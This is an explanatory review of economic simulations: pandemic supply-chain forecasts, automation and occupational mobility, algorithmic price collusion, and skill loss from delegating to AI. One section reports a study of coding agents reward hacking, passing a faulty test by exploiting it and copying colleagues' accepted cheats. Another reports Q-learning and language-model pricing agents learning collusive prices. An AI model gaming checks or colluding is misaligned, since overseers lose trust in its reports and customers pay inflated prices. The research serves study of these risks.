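The most striking success in this field is a conditional forecast of Britain's GDP. In May 2020, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues predicted in *Production networks and epidemic spreading* that GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than in the last quarter of 2019. The first official estimate was a fall of 22.1%. More than half of the second quarter had passed when they published, but official output figures were available only up to the first quarter.

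The forecast by Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues was more accurate than the Bank of England's and the median of other institutions, whichever of their two papers' figures are used. Their original paper gave those predictions as falls of 25% and about 15%. *In and out of lockdown* (2021), their later review of their own forecast, gave 30% and 16.6%.

The Austrian model simulates individual people and firms, whereas this one treats each of its 55 industries as a single firm and all consumers as one household. It can therefore show that restaurants suffer more than banks, but not which restaurants close or who loses a job.

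The model advances one day at a time. Each industry receives orders from consumers and from other industries, and its output that day is the smallest of three quantities:

output = min(what its workers can make, what its stocks of inputs allow, what customers have ordered)

A lockdown reduces the first quantity where people can't work from home and aren't allowed to go to work. Fear of infection reduces the third. The damage then spreads to suppliers and customers. When restaurants close, they stop ordering food, so food manufacturers lose sales and order less packaging. When a chemical plant lacks workers, its customers use up their stocks and eventually stop production, even if they have enough workers and plenty of orders. People who lose income as a result spend less, which reduces orders further.

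The second quantity is the difficult one. Economists call the rule that links inputs to output a production function. The strictest version, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, treats every input as essential. Input-output tables show that steelmakers buy from restaurants, presumably for their canteens and for entertaining clients, so under the Leontief rule a steel mill would have to stop when its canteen closes. In the most lenient version, called linear, any input can replace any other, so a mill with no iron could make steel from extra canteen meals.

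Pichler and colleagues wanted something in between but had no data to calibrate it, so they had the consultancy IHS Markit ask 30 industry analysts whether each industry could continue for two months without each of its inputs. In the forecast, only inputs the analysts rated as critical could halt production.

The choice of production function greatly affected the forecast. For their review, Pichler and colleagues ran 30 versions of the model, pairing each of six estimates of how many people the lockdown kept from work with each of five production functions. With almost the same lockdown shock as in the original forecast, the economy shrinks by about half under the Leontief rule and by roughly 17% under the linear rule, which is close to other forecasters' median. Among the three production functions based on the analysts' survey, the choice mattered much less, and the estimate of the lockdown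 shock mattered more. Most of the 30 versions missed by less than 10 percentage points. Pichler and colleagues had already warned in their original paper that the results were very sensitive to the production function.

### How much of it was luck

The review's findings on this question are mixed. The lockdown shock in the original forecast was based on the Italian government's list of essential industries. British rules were much looser, closing shops, restaurants and leisure businesses but not factories. When the researchers used the British rules as written, every production function except Leontief's predicted a fall that was 8 to 12 points too small. The Italian list worked better because many British firms, including nearly all car manufacturers, shut down without being ordered to. The model does not represent firms' decisions to close for their workers' safety, but the forecast included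 the effect of these closures because the Italian rules made them compulsory.

Better data did not improve the forecast of total output either. After the researchers corrected an error in the real estate sector and obtained British figures for firms' stocks, the same production function missed total output by 2.5 points, compared with 0.6 for the original forecast. Some of the original forecast's errors must have cancelled out, since it also assumed that all restrictions on work would end on 23 May, whereas many shops had to wait until 15 June and restaurants until July.

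The results for individual industries are better evidence that the supply-chain mechanism is real, because there are dozens of them and they can't all be right by luck. In the version of the model that the researchers preferred with hindsight, the average error for an industry was about 12 points, against 14 in the original forecast, and the correlation between predicted and actual output was 0.75. The lockdown caused almost no direct shock to public administration or to a group of scientific and technical services. The model correctly predicted that public administration would carry on as normal and that the technical services would shrink because their business customers would order less. Output from the technical services fell to about 75% of its earlier level. The model also correctly predicted that cement makers would recover in June along with the construction firms that buy from them.

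The model also made some large errors. It predicted car production at 63% of its normal level for the quarter, but the actual level was slightly above 20%. It predicted air transport at about 50%, when the actual figure was 3%, because it assumed that firms would still send people on business trips.

The original paper was written to compare ways of ending the lockdown, the kind of policy-level question an AI system might ask about delegation. Pichler and colleagues estimated that another month of lockdown would leave GDP at 74% of its earlier level. Reopening only manufacturing, construction and similar industries would raise it to 76%, reopening everything except consumer-facing businesses to 82%, and reopening everything to 84%. They found that reopening just a few industries could reduce total output, because those industries would compete for scarce inputs. The British government followed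 one path, so nobody can check the estimates for the others. The accurate forecast for the path it took gives those estimates limited support, because several versions of the model predicted total output about equally well but differed in their assumptions about how easily firms can manage without an input.

One experiment in the review is a reason for caution. The researchers cut the workforce of the machinery repair and installation industry by 80%. The industry makes up less than half a per cent of the British economy, but in the preferred version of the model total output fell by about half within a month. The same shock to other personal and recreational services, a much larger industry, reduced output by 6%. Firms would probably find workarounds that the analysts' ratings don't include, though an economy without repairs might really collapse that quickly.

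### Can such models fit anything?

The standard objection to agent-based models of the economy is that they have too many free parameters, or adjustable numbers. In 1980, the economist Christopher Sims wrote of a "wilderness" of bounded rationality. Perfect rationality takes only one form, but a modeller who doesn't assume it has to choose among countless ways to fall short of it. Critics add that with enough choices, a modeller can reproduce any pattern in the data.

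To test their software, Meligrana and colleagues used an optimiser to find values for 17 numbers in the Austrian model, including tax rates and households' spending habits, that would make the economy grow as fast as possible. Simulated GDP growth over four quarters reached about 150%. The model's rules alone don't rule out absurd results, so avoiding them depends on the numbers fed into the model.

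Poledna and colleagues answer the objection in two ways. First, they take most of the numbers from records, which leaves the modeller less freedom to adjust them. For example, every household in the model pays income tax at 21.3% because that was the average rate across the country. Second, they test the model out of sample. A model adjusted to reproduce the accidents of one decade will usually do badly in the next, because those accidents won't recur. The Austrian model did not do badly, so adjustment alone doesn't explain its fit to the starting data.

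This is a good answer to the charge that the model could have matched anything, but it doesn't establish that the model's households and firms behave like real ones. An AR(1), which has no households or firms, predicted Austria's output equally well, and the VECM did better, so accurate output forecasts are weak evidence about how people behave. Forecasting separate industries is a more demanding test, because a wrong account of who buys from whom should show up there. The British model did reasonably well on this test, and the Austrian one had mixed results.

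A second limit is the short test period. The decade from 2010 to 2019 contains only three non-overlapping three-year periods, so the 39 starting dates provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Nobody has tested these models over twenty or thirty years, and Poledna and colleagues say they have yet to add long-run trends in productivity and population.

Over such a period, delegation to AI would change much of what the models hold fixed. In the Austrian model, tax rates, unemployment benefit rules, the list of industries and the amount of labour a firm needs per unit of output stay the same throughout a run. This is a reasonable simplification over three years, but firms would change the amount of labour they need per unit of output by handing work to AI systems.

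Claims about institutions are even further from what the tests cover. The public bodies in the Austrian model buy goods and services, but they don't decide planning applications, and nobody votes or makes complaints. The model doesn't represent people's influence over the state, so even perfect forecasts of output would provide no evidence on whether AI would weaken that influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

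## A model of workers moving between occupations as tasks are automated

*Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of the American labour market to study what happens to workers when machines take over part of their work, which forecasts of national output don't show. In the model, workers' prospects depend on what happens to other people's jobs as well as their own. For example, childcare is hard to automate, but people who lose other jobs can often move into it and compete with the workers already there.

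### The rules

The model divides American jobs into 464 occupations and links them in a network. The strength of the link from one occupation to another reflects how often people who left the first took a job in the second between 2010 and 2017. A job-seeker gives her own occupation a weight of 55% and splits the other 45% according to these past moves.

Automation changes the target demand, which is the number of jobs employers want in each occupation. It removes a share of each occupation's working hours, and the model assumes that everyone then works fewer hours, so the total number of jobs stays the same. Occupations with little automation therefore gain jobs. The targets shift over 30 years, with most of the change happening within a span of about ten years.

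Each step lasts 6.75 weeks. For each occupation, *e* is the number of people working, *v* the number of vacancies, *d* = *e* + *v* the current demand and *D* the target. On average, a step works like this:

1. Employers lay off δu·*e* + (1 − δu)·γ·max(0, *d* − *D*) workers. The first term is ordinary turnover, and the second removes part of any surplus.
2. Employers open δv·*e* + (1 − δv)·γ·max(0, *D* − *d*) vacancies, by the same logic.
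3. Each unemployed person sends one application. The chance that someone from occupation *i* applies to occupation *j* is *v*ⱼ*A*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ*v*ₖ*A*ᵢₖ, where *A* is the weight of the link.
4. Each vacancy with at least one applicant goes to one of them at random. If *s* applications arrive for *v* vacancies, employers hire about *v*·(1 − exp(−*s*/*v*)) people, because some vacancies attract several applicants and others none.

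People who lose their jobs in one step can't apply until the next, and new vacancies don't accept applications until then either.

### Three occupations over a year

Suppose an economy has only three occupations, clerk, carer and technician, with 1,000 jobs each. In each occupation, 983 people work, 17 jobs are vacant and 44 people are unemployed. Clerks who switch occupation become carers, and carers who switch become clerks. Technicians never switch, and nobody else can become one.

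Automation now removes 80% of clerks' hours and 10% of everybody else's. If working hours stayed the same, there would be work for 200 clerks, 900 carers and 900 technicians. Shorter hours multiply these numbers by 1.5, so the targets are 300, 1,350 and 1,350. To keep the example short, the targets change in a single step. γ has the original model's value of 0.16, and δu and δv are both 0.016, which keeps all the numbers steady before the shock.

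In the first step, employers have 700 more clerical jobs than they need, so they lay off about 110 clerks on top of the usual 16. Care and technical work each gain about 55 extra vacancies. In the second step, 154 clerks are looking for work, and about 120 of them apply for care jobs. The share of unemployed carers applying for clerical jobs falls from 45% before the shock to 16%, because most of the vacancies they can apply for are now in care.

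After eight steps, or about a year, the rules give these numbers:

| | Clerks | Carers | Technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target number of jobs | 300 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| People working (983 at the start) | 470 | 1,225 | 1,010 |
| Vacancies (17 at the start) | 8 | 36 | 251 |
| Unemployed (44 at the start) | 276 | 83 | 17 |
| Unemployment rate (4.3% at the start) | 37% | 6.3% | 1.6% |

Carers and technicians had the same level of automation and the same growth in demand, yet unemployment rose among carers and fell among technicians, while 251 technical jobs were vacant. An unemployed carer's chance of finding work within one step fell from 36% to 14%. For the first two steps, carers had done slightly better than before, until the queue of clerks grew. *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports the same sequence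 for electricians in the full model.

### Results for the United States

In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' main scenario, which uses automation scores by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, unemployment rises from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7% and then falls. If every worker could move equally easily into any occupation, it would start at 4.1% and peak at 4.7%. Long-term unemployment (more than 27 weeks) rises from 2.1% to about 2.6% with the real network of occupations and hardly changes without it.

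Dispatchers and pharmacy aides have the same automation score, 0.72. In the simulation, long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by about 17% among pharmacy aides, who can move more easily into growing occupations. Long-term unemployment also rises among childcare workers and electricians, whose scores are below 0.2. Low-wage occupations are more likely than high-wage ones to be harmed by their position in the network of occupations. Adding links between occupations with similar work activities, to imitate retraining, reduced the damage.

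The model keeps the total number of jobs constant, so this rise in unemployment comes entirely from a mismatch between the jobs and the people looking for them. For the same reason, the model can't be used to predict whether AI will reduce the overall demand for human work, as many people fear. It also has no wages, so employers can't offer more money to fill empty posts, and where workers live doesn't affect which jobs they can get.

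The researchers calibrated the model to the Beveridge curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when vacancies are plentiful. After a recession, unemployment is usually higher than it was before at the same level of vacancies, so the curve traces an anticlockwise loop. The model reproduces this loop for the United States from 2007 to 2018, but the researchers chose δu, δv and the length of a step to fit it. With other values of δu and δv, the simulated loop runs clockwise. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overfitted the curve. A second calibration that didn't use the curve changed the exact numbers but not the overall pattern of results. They had no data for γ, the speed at which employers adjust, and set it to ten times δu. Halving or doubling it made little difference to the results.

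### The scores come from outside

The model takes its automation scores from Frey and Osborne, who asked experts whether 70 occupations could be automated, then trained an algorithm on the answers to score 702 occupations. Each score is the probability that automating the occupation is technically possible. The mobility model treats it as the share of the occupation's work that will disappear, so a 72% chance that machines could do a dispatcher's job becomes a loss of 72% of dispatchers' hours. The modelers say they did this for simplicity. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk, and the Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work* defends that figure as an estimate of exposure rather than a prediction.

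An error in these scores carries directly into the results, because employers in the model hire and fire until they reach the targets, and the model has no wages or prices that could react and reveal the mistake. If automation really removes 40% of the clerks' hours in the example, not 80%, the correct targets are 750 clerks, 1,125 carers and 1,125 technicians. The model would have predicted a loss of 700 clerical jobs instead of 250, and its targets for the other two occupations would also be wrong.

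The model's unemployment forecast depends on which scores it uses. The first scenario predicts a decade of higher unemployment. A second scenario uses scores from Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who rated occupations by how suitable their tasks are for machine learning, and it shows no noticeable change in total unemployment. This is because the scores are similar for most occupations, and the model responds only to differences between them. If automation removed 70% of the hours in every occupation, the targets would not change.

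The scores have a mixed record against later data. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) compared several sets of scores with American unemployment claims from 2010 to 2020. The sets barely agreed with each other, and none was a good predictor alone. In the 2023 version by Frank and colleagues, Frey and Osborne's scores explained 0.1% of the variation in unemployment risk, and the best single set explained 10.7%. All the sets together explained 18 percentage points more of the variation than education, skills, season and region did alone. The claims data use broad occupational groups, which may hide differences that finer scores would show.

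*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) is somewhat more favorable to Frey and Osborne. Between 2019 and 2024, employment trends were weaker in occupations with high or moderate scores than in those with low ones. Chicago Fed slides from the same project show substantial gains and losses within all three groups. This is roughly what the mobility model would predict, but many other causes, including the pandemic, could also produce it.

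Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, tries to avoid using outside scores. In this simulation, AI systems apply for jobs alongside people, and firms decide whom to hire. Unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points when AI costs 70% as much as a human worker, and by 9.2 points when it costs the same, because firms no longer gain the savings that let them expand and hire. The number of people displaced depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, so the modeller has to estimate that response accurately instead of relying on accurate scores.

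### Newer versions and what their makers checked

*Skill and spatial mismatches for sustainable development in Brazil* (2025) extends the approach to regions, so workers face barriers of distance as well as skill. It also finds that occupations with the same change in demand end up with different unemployment. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) adds wages in a more conventional economic model. It finds that automation and AI tend to affect occupations that are related to each other, and that a standard model that leaves this out would overestimate the benefit of switching occupations by up to half. Both papers support the idea that workers' options for leaving an occupation matter, but they also rely on models, so the idea still needs an empirical test.

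Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model*, sought a better way to calibrate the original model. They used a neural network to infer δu, δv and the 55% weight from the model's output, much as Wiese and colleagues had done for their model of national economies. To check the method, they generated data with the 2021 paper's values and tested whether the network could recover them. It largely did, although one version produced overconfident estimates. This is a useful check of the method, but it doesn't show that the 2021 values are right, because the data came from the model itself. Lopes Alves and colleagues say that a lack of real data on job transitions limited their validation.

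*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 workers in China over five years. A language model decides whether each worker stays put, learns new skills, changes occupation or leaves work, while written rules set the wages and the chances of success. Over the five years, the average wage of the top tenth rises from 5.3 to 7.7 times that of the bottom tenth. Three other language models produce even wider gaps.

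The starting population closely matched official Chinese statistics, but Hu and colleagues did not compare the later wage gap with real data. They describe their results as "mechanism-based evidence rather than validated forecasts". Averaged over 30 simulations, the wage ratio ends at 7.3 with AI and 6.4 in the control runs without it, so more than half of the increase happens even when there is no AI shock. If the workers choose at random, AI makes no clear difference. The simulated effect of AI therefore depends on the language model's predictions of how Chinese workers would react, and nobody has checked those predictions against real Chinese workers. The simulation also uses an outside estimate that 54% of Chinese jobs are at risk to set how often highly exposed workers leave their posts.

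### What would test the mobility model

Total unemployment would be a poor test of the model, since recessions and pandemics move it by more than the 1.4-point change in the main scenario. Employment by occupation isn't enough either, because Frank and colleagues found only a weak link between an occupation's share of employment and its risk of unemployment, and in some places both rose.

The most informative data would be long-term unemployment by last occupation. Among equally automated occupations, it should rise more in those that displaced workers can easily enter and in those whose workers usually move to occupations that are now shrinking. It would be good evidence for the model if this happened and the network improved on predictions from the automation scores alone. It would count against the model if dispatchers and pharmacy aides fared alike despite usually moving to different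 occupations, or if the differences were unrelated to the network.

Researchers could also test the network separately from the scores by feeding in the actual changes in demand for each occupation and checking whether the model predicts who became unemployed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues similarly suggest calibrating the model on changes in employment by occupation during past recessions.

Nobody appears to have published either comparison. The studies by Frank and Broady and their colleagues test the automation scores that the model takes as input, but not its account of how workers move.

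*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) commits to a prediction for a specific year. It found almost no correlation (−0.04) between its exposure scores and changes in American employment from 2023 to 2024, and predicted that the correlation for the following year would be below −0.15. The mobility model's predictions aren't tied to specific years, so anyone checking its prediction for dispatchers would first have to decide in which year the shock began.

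## Prices set by learning algorithms, in simulation and in petrol stations

Many firms now let software set their prices, and some of this software learns from its results. Economists worry that rival firms' programs could learn to keep prices high without being told to. Competition authorities would find this hard to stop, because they typically act only against explicit agreements between firms. Researchers have simulated this kind of pricing and have also looked for the effect in a real market.

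### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two firms, each selling one product at a price set by a Q-learning program. Some of BiosGroup's simulated dealers also used Q-learning. The program keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a situation, here the pair of prices both firms charged in the last period, and each column is a price the firm could charge next. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. The cell for situation *s* and price *a*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the total profit the firm will make from now on if it charges *a*.

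After each period, the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α)·*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α·(π + δ·max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′))

Here π is the profit the firm has just made, *s*′ is the new situation, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest estimate in the new situation's row. The researchers set δ to 0.95, so profit one period later counts for 5% less. The size of each correction depends on α. Suppose α is 0.15, the cell contains 6,000, the firm has just made 323, and the highest estimate in the new row is 6,400. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6,000 + 0.15 × (323 + 0.95 × 6,400), or about 6,060.

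To fill in the table, the program also has to try prices that look unprofitable. It starts by choosing at random and gradually shifts to the price with the highest estimate. In the version that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, it still chooses at random two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, and about 2% of the time after a million. The programs start with no information about the customers and can't send each other messages. A run ends when, for both programs, the price with the highest estimate in each situation has stayed the same for 100,000 periods. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

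### Competitive, learned and joint-profit prices

The paper's standard settings are simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose there are 1,000 potential customers in each period and each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of customers who buy from the first firm is

e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1)

The final 1 represents people who buy from neither firm. If each firm considers only the current period and chooses its most profitable price given the other's, both charge the competitive price of 1.473. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.925, which maximises their joint profit. When the two programs settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78.

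| | Price | Buyers per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1.473 | 471 | 222.9 |
| Learned | 1.78 | 414 | 323.0 |
| Joint-profit | 1.925 | 365 | 337.5 |

Calvano and colleagues measure how far the programs get from competition towards monopoly:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-profit maximum − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 when the firms earn as much as a monopolist would. At a price of 1.78, Δ is (323.0 − 222.9) / (337.5 − 222.9), or 87%.

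The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of α and the speed at which random choices die out, and the average Δ was between 70% and 90% throughout. In the combination they studied most closely, it was 85%. It fell to 64% with three firms, to 56% with four, and to below 60% when a firm entered and left the market at random. None of these changes brought prices close to the competitive level.

### Forcing one program to undercut

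Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by punishing anyone who undercuts. High prices alone don't establish it, because programs that have learned badly might also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment by waiting until the programs had settled, forcing one of them to cut its price for a single period, and then letting both follow the strategies they had learned.

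When two programs both charge 1.78 and the researchers force one down to 1.58, its profit in that period rises from 323 to 355 because it takes customers from its rival. In the next period, the rival cuts its price to about 1.54, and the first program, now free to choose, charges about 1.55. At those prices, the program that undercut earns only 249, which is 74 less than it earned originally and more than cancels its earlier gain of 32. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. Across all the price cuts the researchers tried, undercutting typically reduced the program's discounted profits by 3% to 4%, and it was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

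Two further checks support the same reading. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish a rival, and they priced almost competitively. When the researchers gave future profits much less weight, by lowering δ to 0.35, Δ fell to 16%. Bad learning would have kept prices high in both cases. The learned strategies were still imperfect, since in about half the runs at least one program could have earned very slightly more against its rival with a different strategy.

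### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in German petrol stations, where learning software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report their prices, so the researchers had detailed price data. But nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did from their prices.

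Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the paper, describe its method and main figures in a shorter article, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers tracked four aspects of a station's pricing that the software should affect: how often the price changes in a day, how fast the station responds to competitors, how strongly it responds to the price of crude oil, and how strongly it responds to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when sellers were promoting the software.

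Stations that buy pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins (the price they charge for fuel minus what they paid for it). For example, a manager who expects good business might be more willing to buy the software. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since headquarters may subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to any particular station. This removes the local manager's influence, but not the effect of anything else headquarters changed at the same time.

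Adopting the software raised margins by about 15% on average. Assad and colleagues found the increase only at stations with competitors nearby. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, so it more likely weakened competition.

In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station delegated its pricing to the software. They rose by almost 40% compared with markets where no station had it, which would be nearly 4 cents on a margin of 10 cents a litre. A study that looked only at stations whose competitors had not adopted the software would have missed this structural effect.

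The increase was gradual, taking a couple of years according to Frick (2026) in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. In markets where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing, stations also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, while their response to price increases did not change. This resembles the punishment in the simulation, although a simple rule of matching any lower price would produce much the same pattern.

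### How far the petrol prices confirm the simulation

In both the simulation and the German petrol stations, prices rose gradually where competing firms all used learning software. Calvano and colleagues had not calibrated the simulation to petrol prices, which makes this agreement more informative than a fitted match would be. The simulation did not forecast the German price rises, however, because most of the stations that adopted the software apparently did so in 2017, three years before the paper was published.

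Comparing the 40% increase with the simulated Δ would require knowing what German stations would earn under full competition and under monopoly, so the size of the increase is not evidence either way. The cause is also uncertain. The report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says the German results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms learned to collude, which goes further than the evidence allows, because the researchers never saw the software. They don't know whether it used Q-learning, whether it learned to punish, or whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product. If the stations had, the product might have combined their data and coordinated their prices centrally, which is a different mechanism from two independent programs learning by trial and error.

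Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show mathematically that simple automated pricing rules can raise prices even when firms compete rather than collude. A firm has less reason to cut its price if it knows that a rival's software will respond at once. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on language models that compete on price, Brown and MacKay also find that prices rise for everyone when only some firms have the faster technology. This finding fits the German results less well, since margins there did not rise when only one competitor adopted.

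### Learning for a hundred years

The strongest reason to doubt that German stations reproduced the simulation is that the simulated programs learned too slowly. With middling learning settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. Frick notes that German stations change their prices about once an hour. At that pace, 850,000 periods would take 97 years, but the stations' margins rose within a couple of years. If the stations' software did learn to collude, it must have learned faster than the simulated programs or from something besides real sales.

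Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem but replied that their programs began to raise prices long before they settled, and that firms could train their software in a simulated market before using it in a real one. To test the second idea, they paired trained programs with new partners. Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what each program had learned applied only to its old partner. The new pairs then settled in less than a tenth of the original time, though that could still be several years if they set one price an hour.

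The researchers also expected better algorithms to learn faster. A Q-learning program treats each price as unrelated to the others, so learning about 1.74 doesn't improve its estimate for 1.78. Frick used a newer method, soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates the profit from any price and another chooses the price. Each observation also improves the estimates for similar prices. These programs could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years at one period an hour. But learned punishment made undercutting unprofitable in only 36% of the simulations. In the others, undercutting typically gained a firm only hundredths of a percent. The newer method removes most of the gap in speed, but it is less reliable and still slower than the German stations.

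### Pricing with language models

Language models don't need the long training, because their developers have already trained them on other data. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two of them into the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each model received plain-language instructions to maximise its firm's long-term profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was a computer. After each period, each model saw both firms' prices and its own sales.

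Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. The result held when the researchers varied demand at random, made the firms unequal or paired different kinds of pricing agents. They found it again with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those available when they began. In a separate experiment, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models running firms chose quantities of several goods instead of prices, and divided the goods between themselves.

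Fish and colleagues also investigated the cause of the high prices by comparing two sets of instructions that differed in only a few lines. One repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's and produced more written reasoning about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected the price, they stopped a simulation, replaced the model's latest reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run, and resumed the simulation. The model then set substantially higher prices than it did without the replacement.

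This answers the objection about speed well, but it makes the outcome depend on wording that real firms keep private. Fish and colleagues mention a law firm that advises clients not to disclose anything publicly about their pricing algorithms. Some large companies, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, but researchers can't simulate these tools accurately without knowing their instructions.

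Most of the evidence also comes from settings where collusion is unusually easy. *Who Leads and Who Collects* points out that almost all the research covers markets with two firms that use the same algorithm. Theory and experiments with people indicate that collusion becomes harder as the number of firms grows. Calvano and colleagues had already warned that similar programs might coordinate more easily than different ones. Fish and colleagues' results with mixed pairs are evidence against that concern, though a market with many sellers and many kinds of software could still behave differently.

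### Simulating software and simulating people

BiosGroup's Q-learning dealers stood in for human dealers, and nobody could be sure that a human would learn in the same way. A Q-learning program in a pricing simulation is the same sort of program that a firm could install, not a substitute for a person. Fish and colleagues draw this distinction for language models. They study a language model as a new kind of economic actor, whereas other researchers ask it to act as a human subject.

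This removes a large source of error, because the modeller no longer has to guess how the actors behave. Researchers can also do something impossible with people: restart a program from any moment, change one thing and watch what follows, as Calvano and colleagues did with the forced price cut. They suggest that a competition authority could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a copy of its market. Clark and Ershov propose such tests before firms use the software.

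The results still depend on the simulated software matching the software in use, which nobody could check in Germany, and on the invented customers behaving like real ones. In the example above, customers follow a formula and never drive to another town or complain to a newspaper. A company that sold planning software to councils could run hundreds of copies of its own system together and observe how they rank applications, but the applicants and planning officers would still be simulated.

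### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

A simulation needs hardly any stand-ins when the actors are all software. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied groups of AI agents that write programs. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test.

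Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, 7% of these agents cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their colleagues' earlier work, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. As with the petrol stations, the behaviour of a single agent was a poor guide to what a group would do.

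Removing approval from the record reduced copying but did not stop it. Vaid showed agents the same cheat and varied only the record. When a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents copied the cheat, compared with 96% without that line. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. The record had also shown these agents code that worked.

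Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbours without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

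Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how readily cheating spreads than of how often it would start. In one experiment without a planted cheat, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. All the tasks were programming problems, and other kinds of work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat or make cheating harder to copy.

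The choice of model mattered even more than these details. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A simulation of gpt-5.6-luna would have given a badly wrong forecast for a company that used Claude. The ranking of models may also differ in another setting. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from its teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

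## Models of people who rely on AI and lose skill

In the models of jobs and prices, handing a task to a machine doesn't change the abilities of the person who used to do it. But a planning officer who keeps his job and sends his cases to an AI may forget how to decide them. A handful of recent papers model this loss of skill, or other effects of delegation on the people who delegate. Their models are tiny compared with the simulated Austria, and the most developed model of skill loss follows a single person with two equations. Every step is easy to check, but the numbers in the equations are based on hardly any data.

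### Two equations for one learner

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe a person who faces a long series of similar tasks and either does each one alone or gives it to an AI. The model uses four quantities:

- Skill, θ, is the average quality of the person's unaided work, from 0 to 1 (the best possible).
- AI quality, θₐ, is the AI's skill on the same scale, and it stays constant.
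- The delegation level, *p*, is the share of tasks the person gives to the AI.
- Loss measures how far the work falls short. It is (1 − θ)² for a task the person does and (1 − θₐ)² for a task the AI does, so the average loss is (1 − *p*)(1 − θ)² + *p*(1 − θₐ)².

Skill and delegation then change together:

rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ)·[(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ·*p*·θ]

rate of change of *p* = κ·*p*(1 − *p*)·[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

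In the first equation, the term (1 − *p*)(1 − θ) represents learning from practice, which is fastest for people who do most tasks themselves and still have much to learn. The term Δ·*p*·θ represents forgetting, and Δ here sets how fast unused skill fades. In the second equation, the bracket is the person's loss minus the AI's. When the AI's loss is lower, the person delegates more, at a speed set by κ. The factors in front of the brackets only keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

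If the delegation level never changes, skill settles at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*). When Δ is 2, a person who delegates 15% of tasks ends with a skill of 0.74, and one who delegates 30% ends with 0.54. Delegating slightly more leads to slightly lower final skill, and starting skill doesn't affect the final level.
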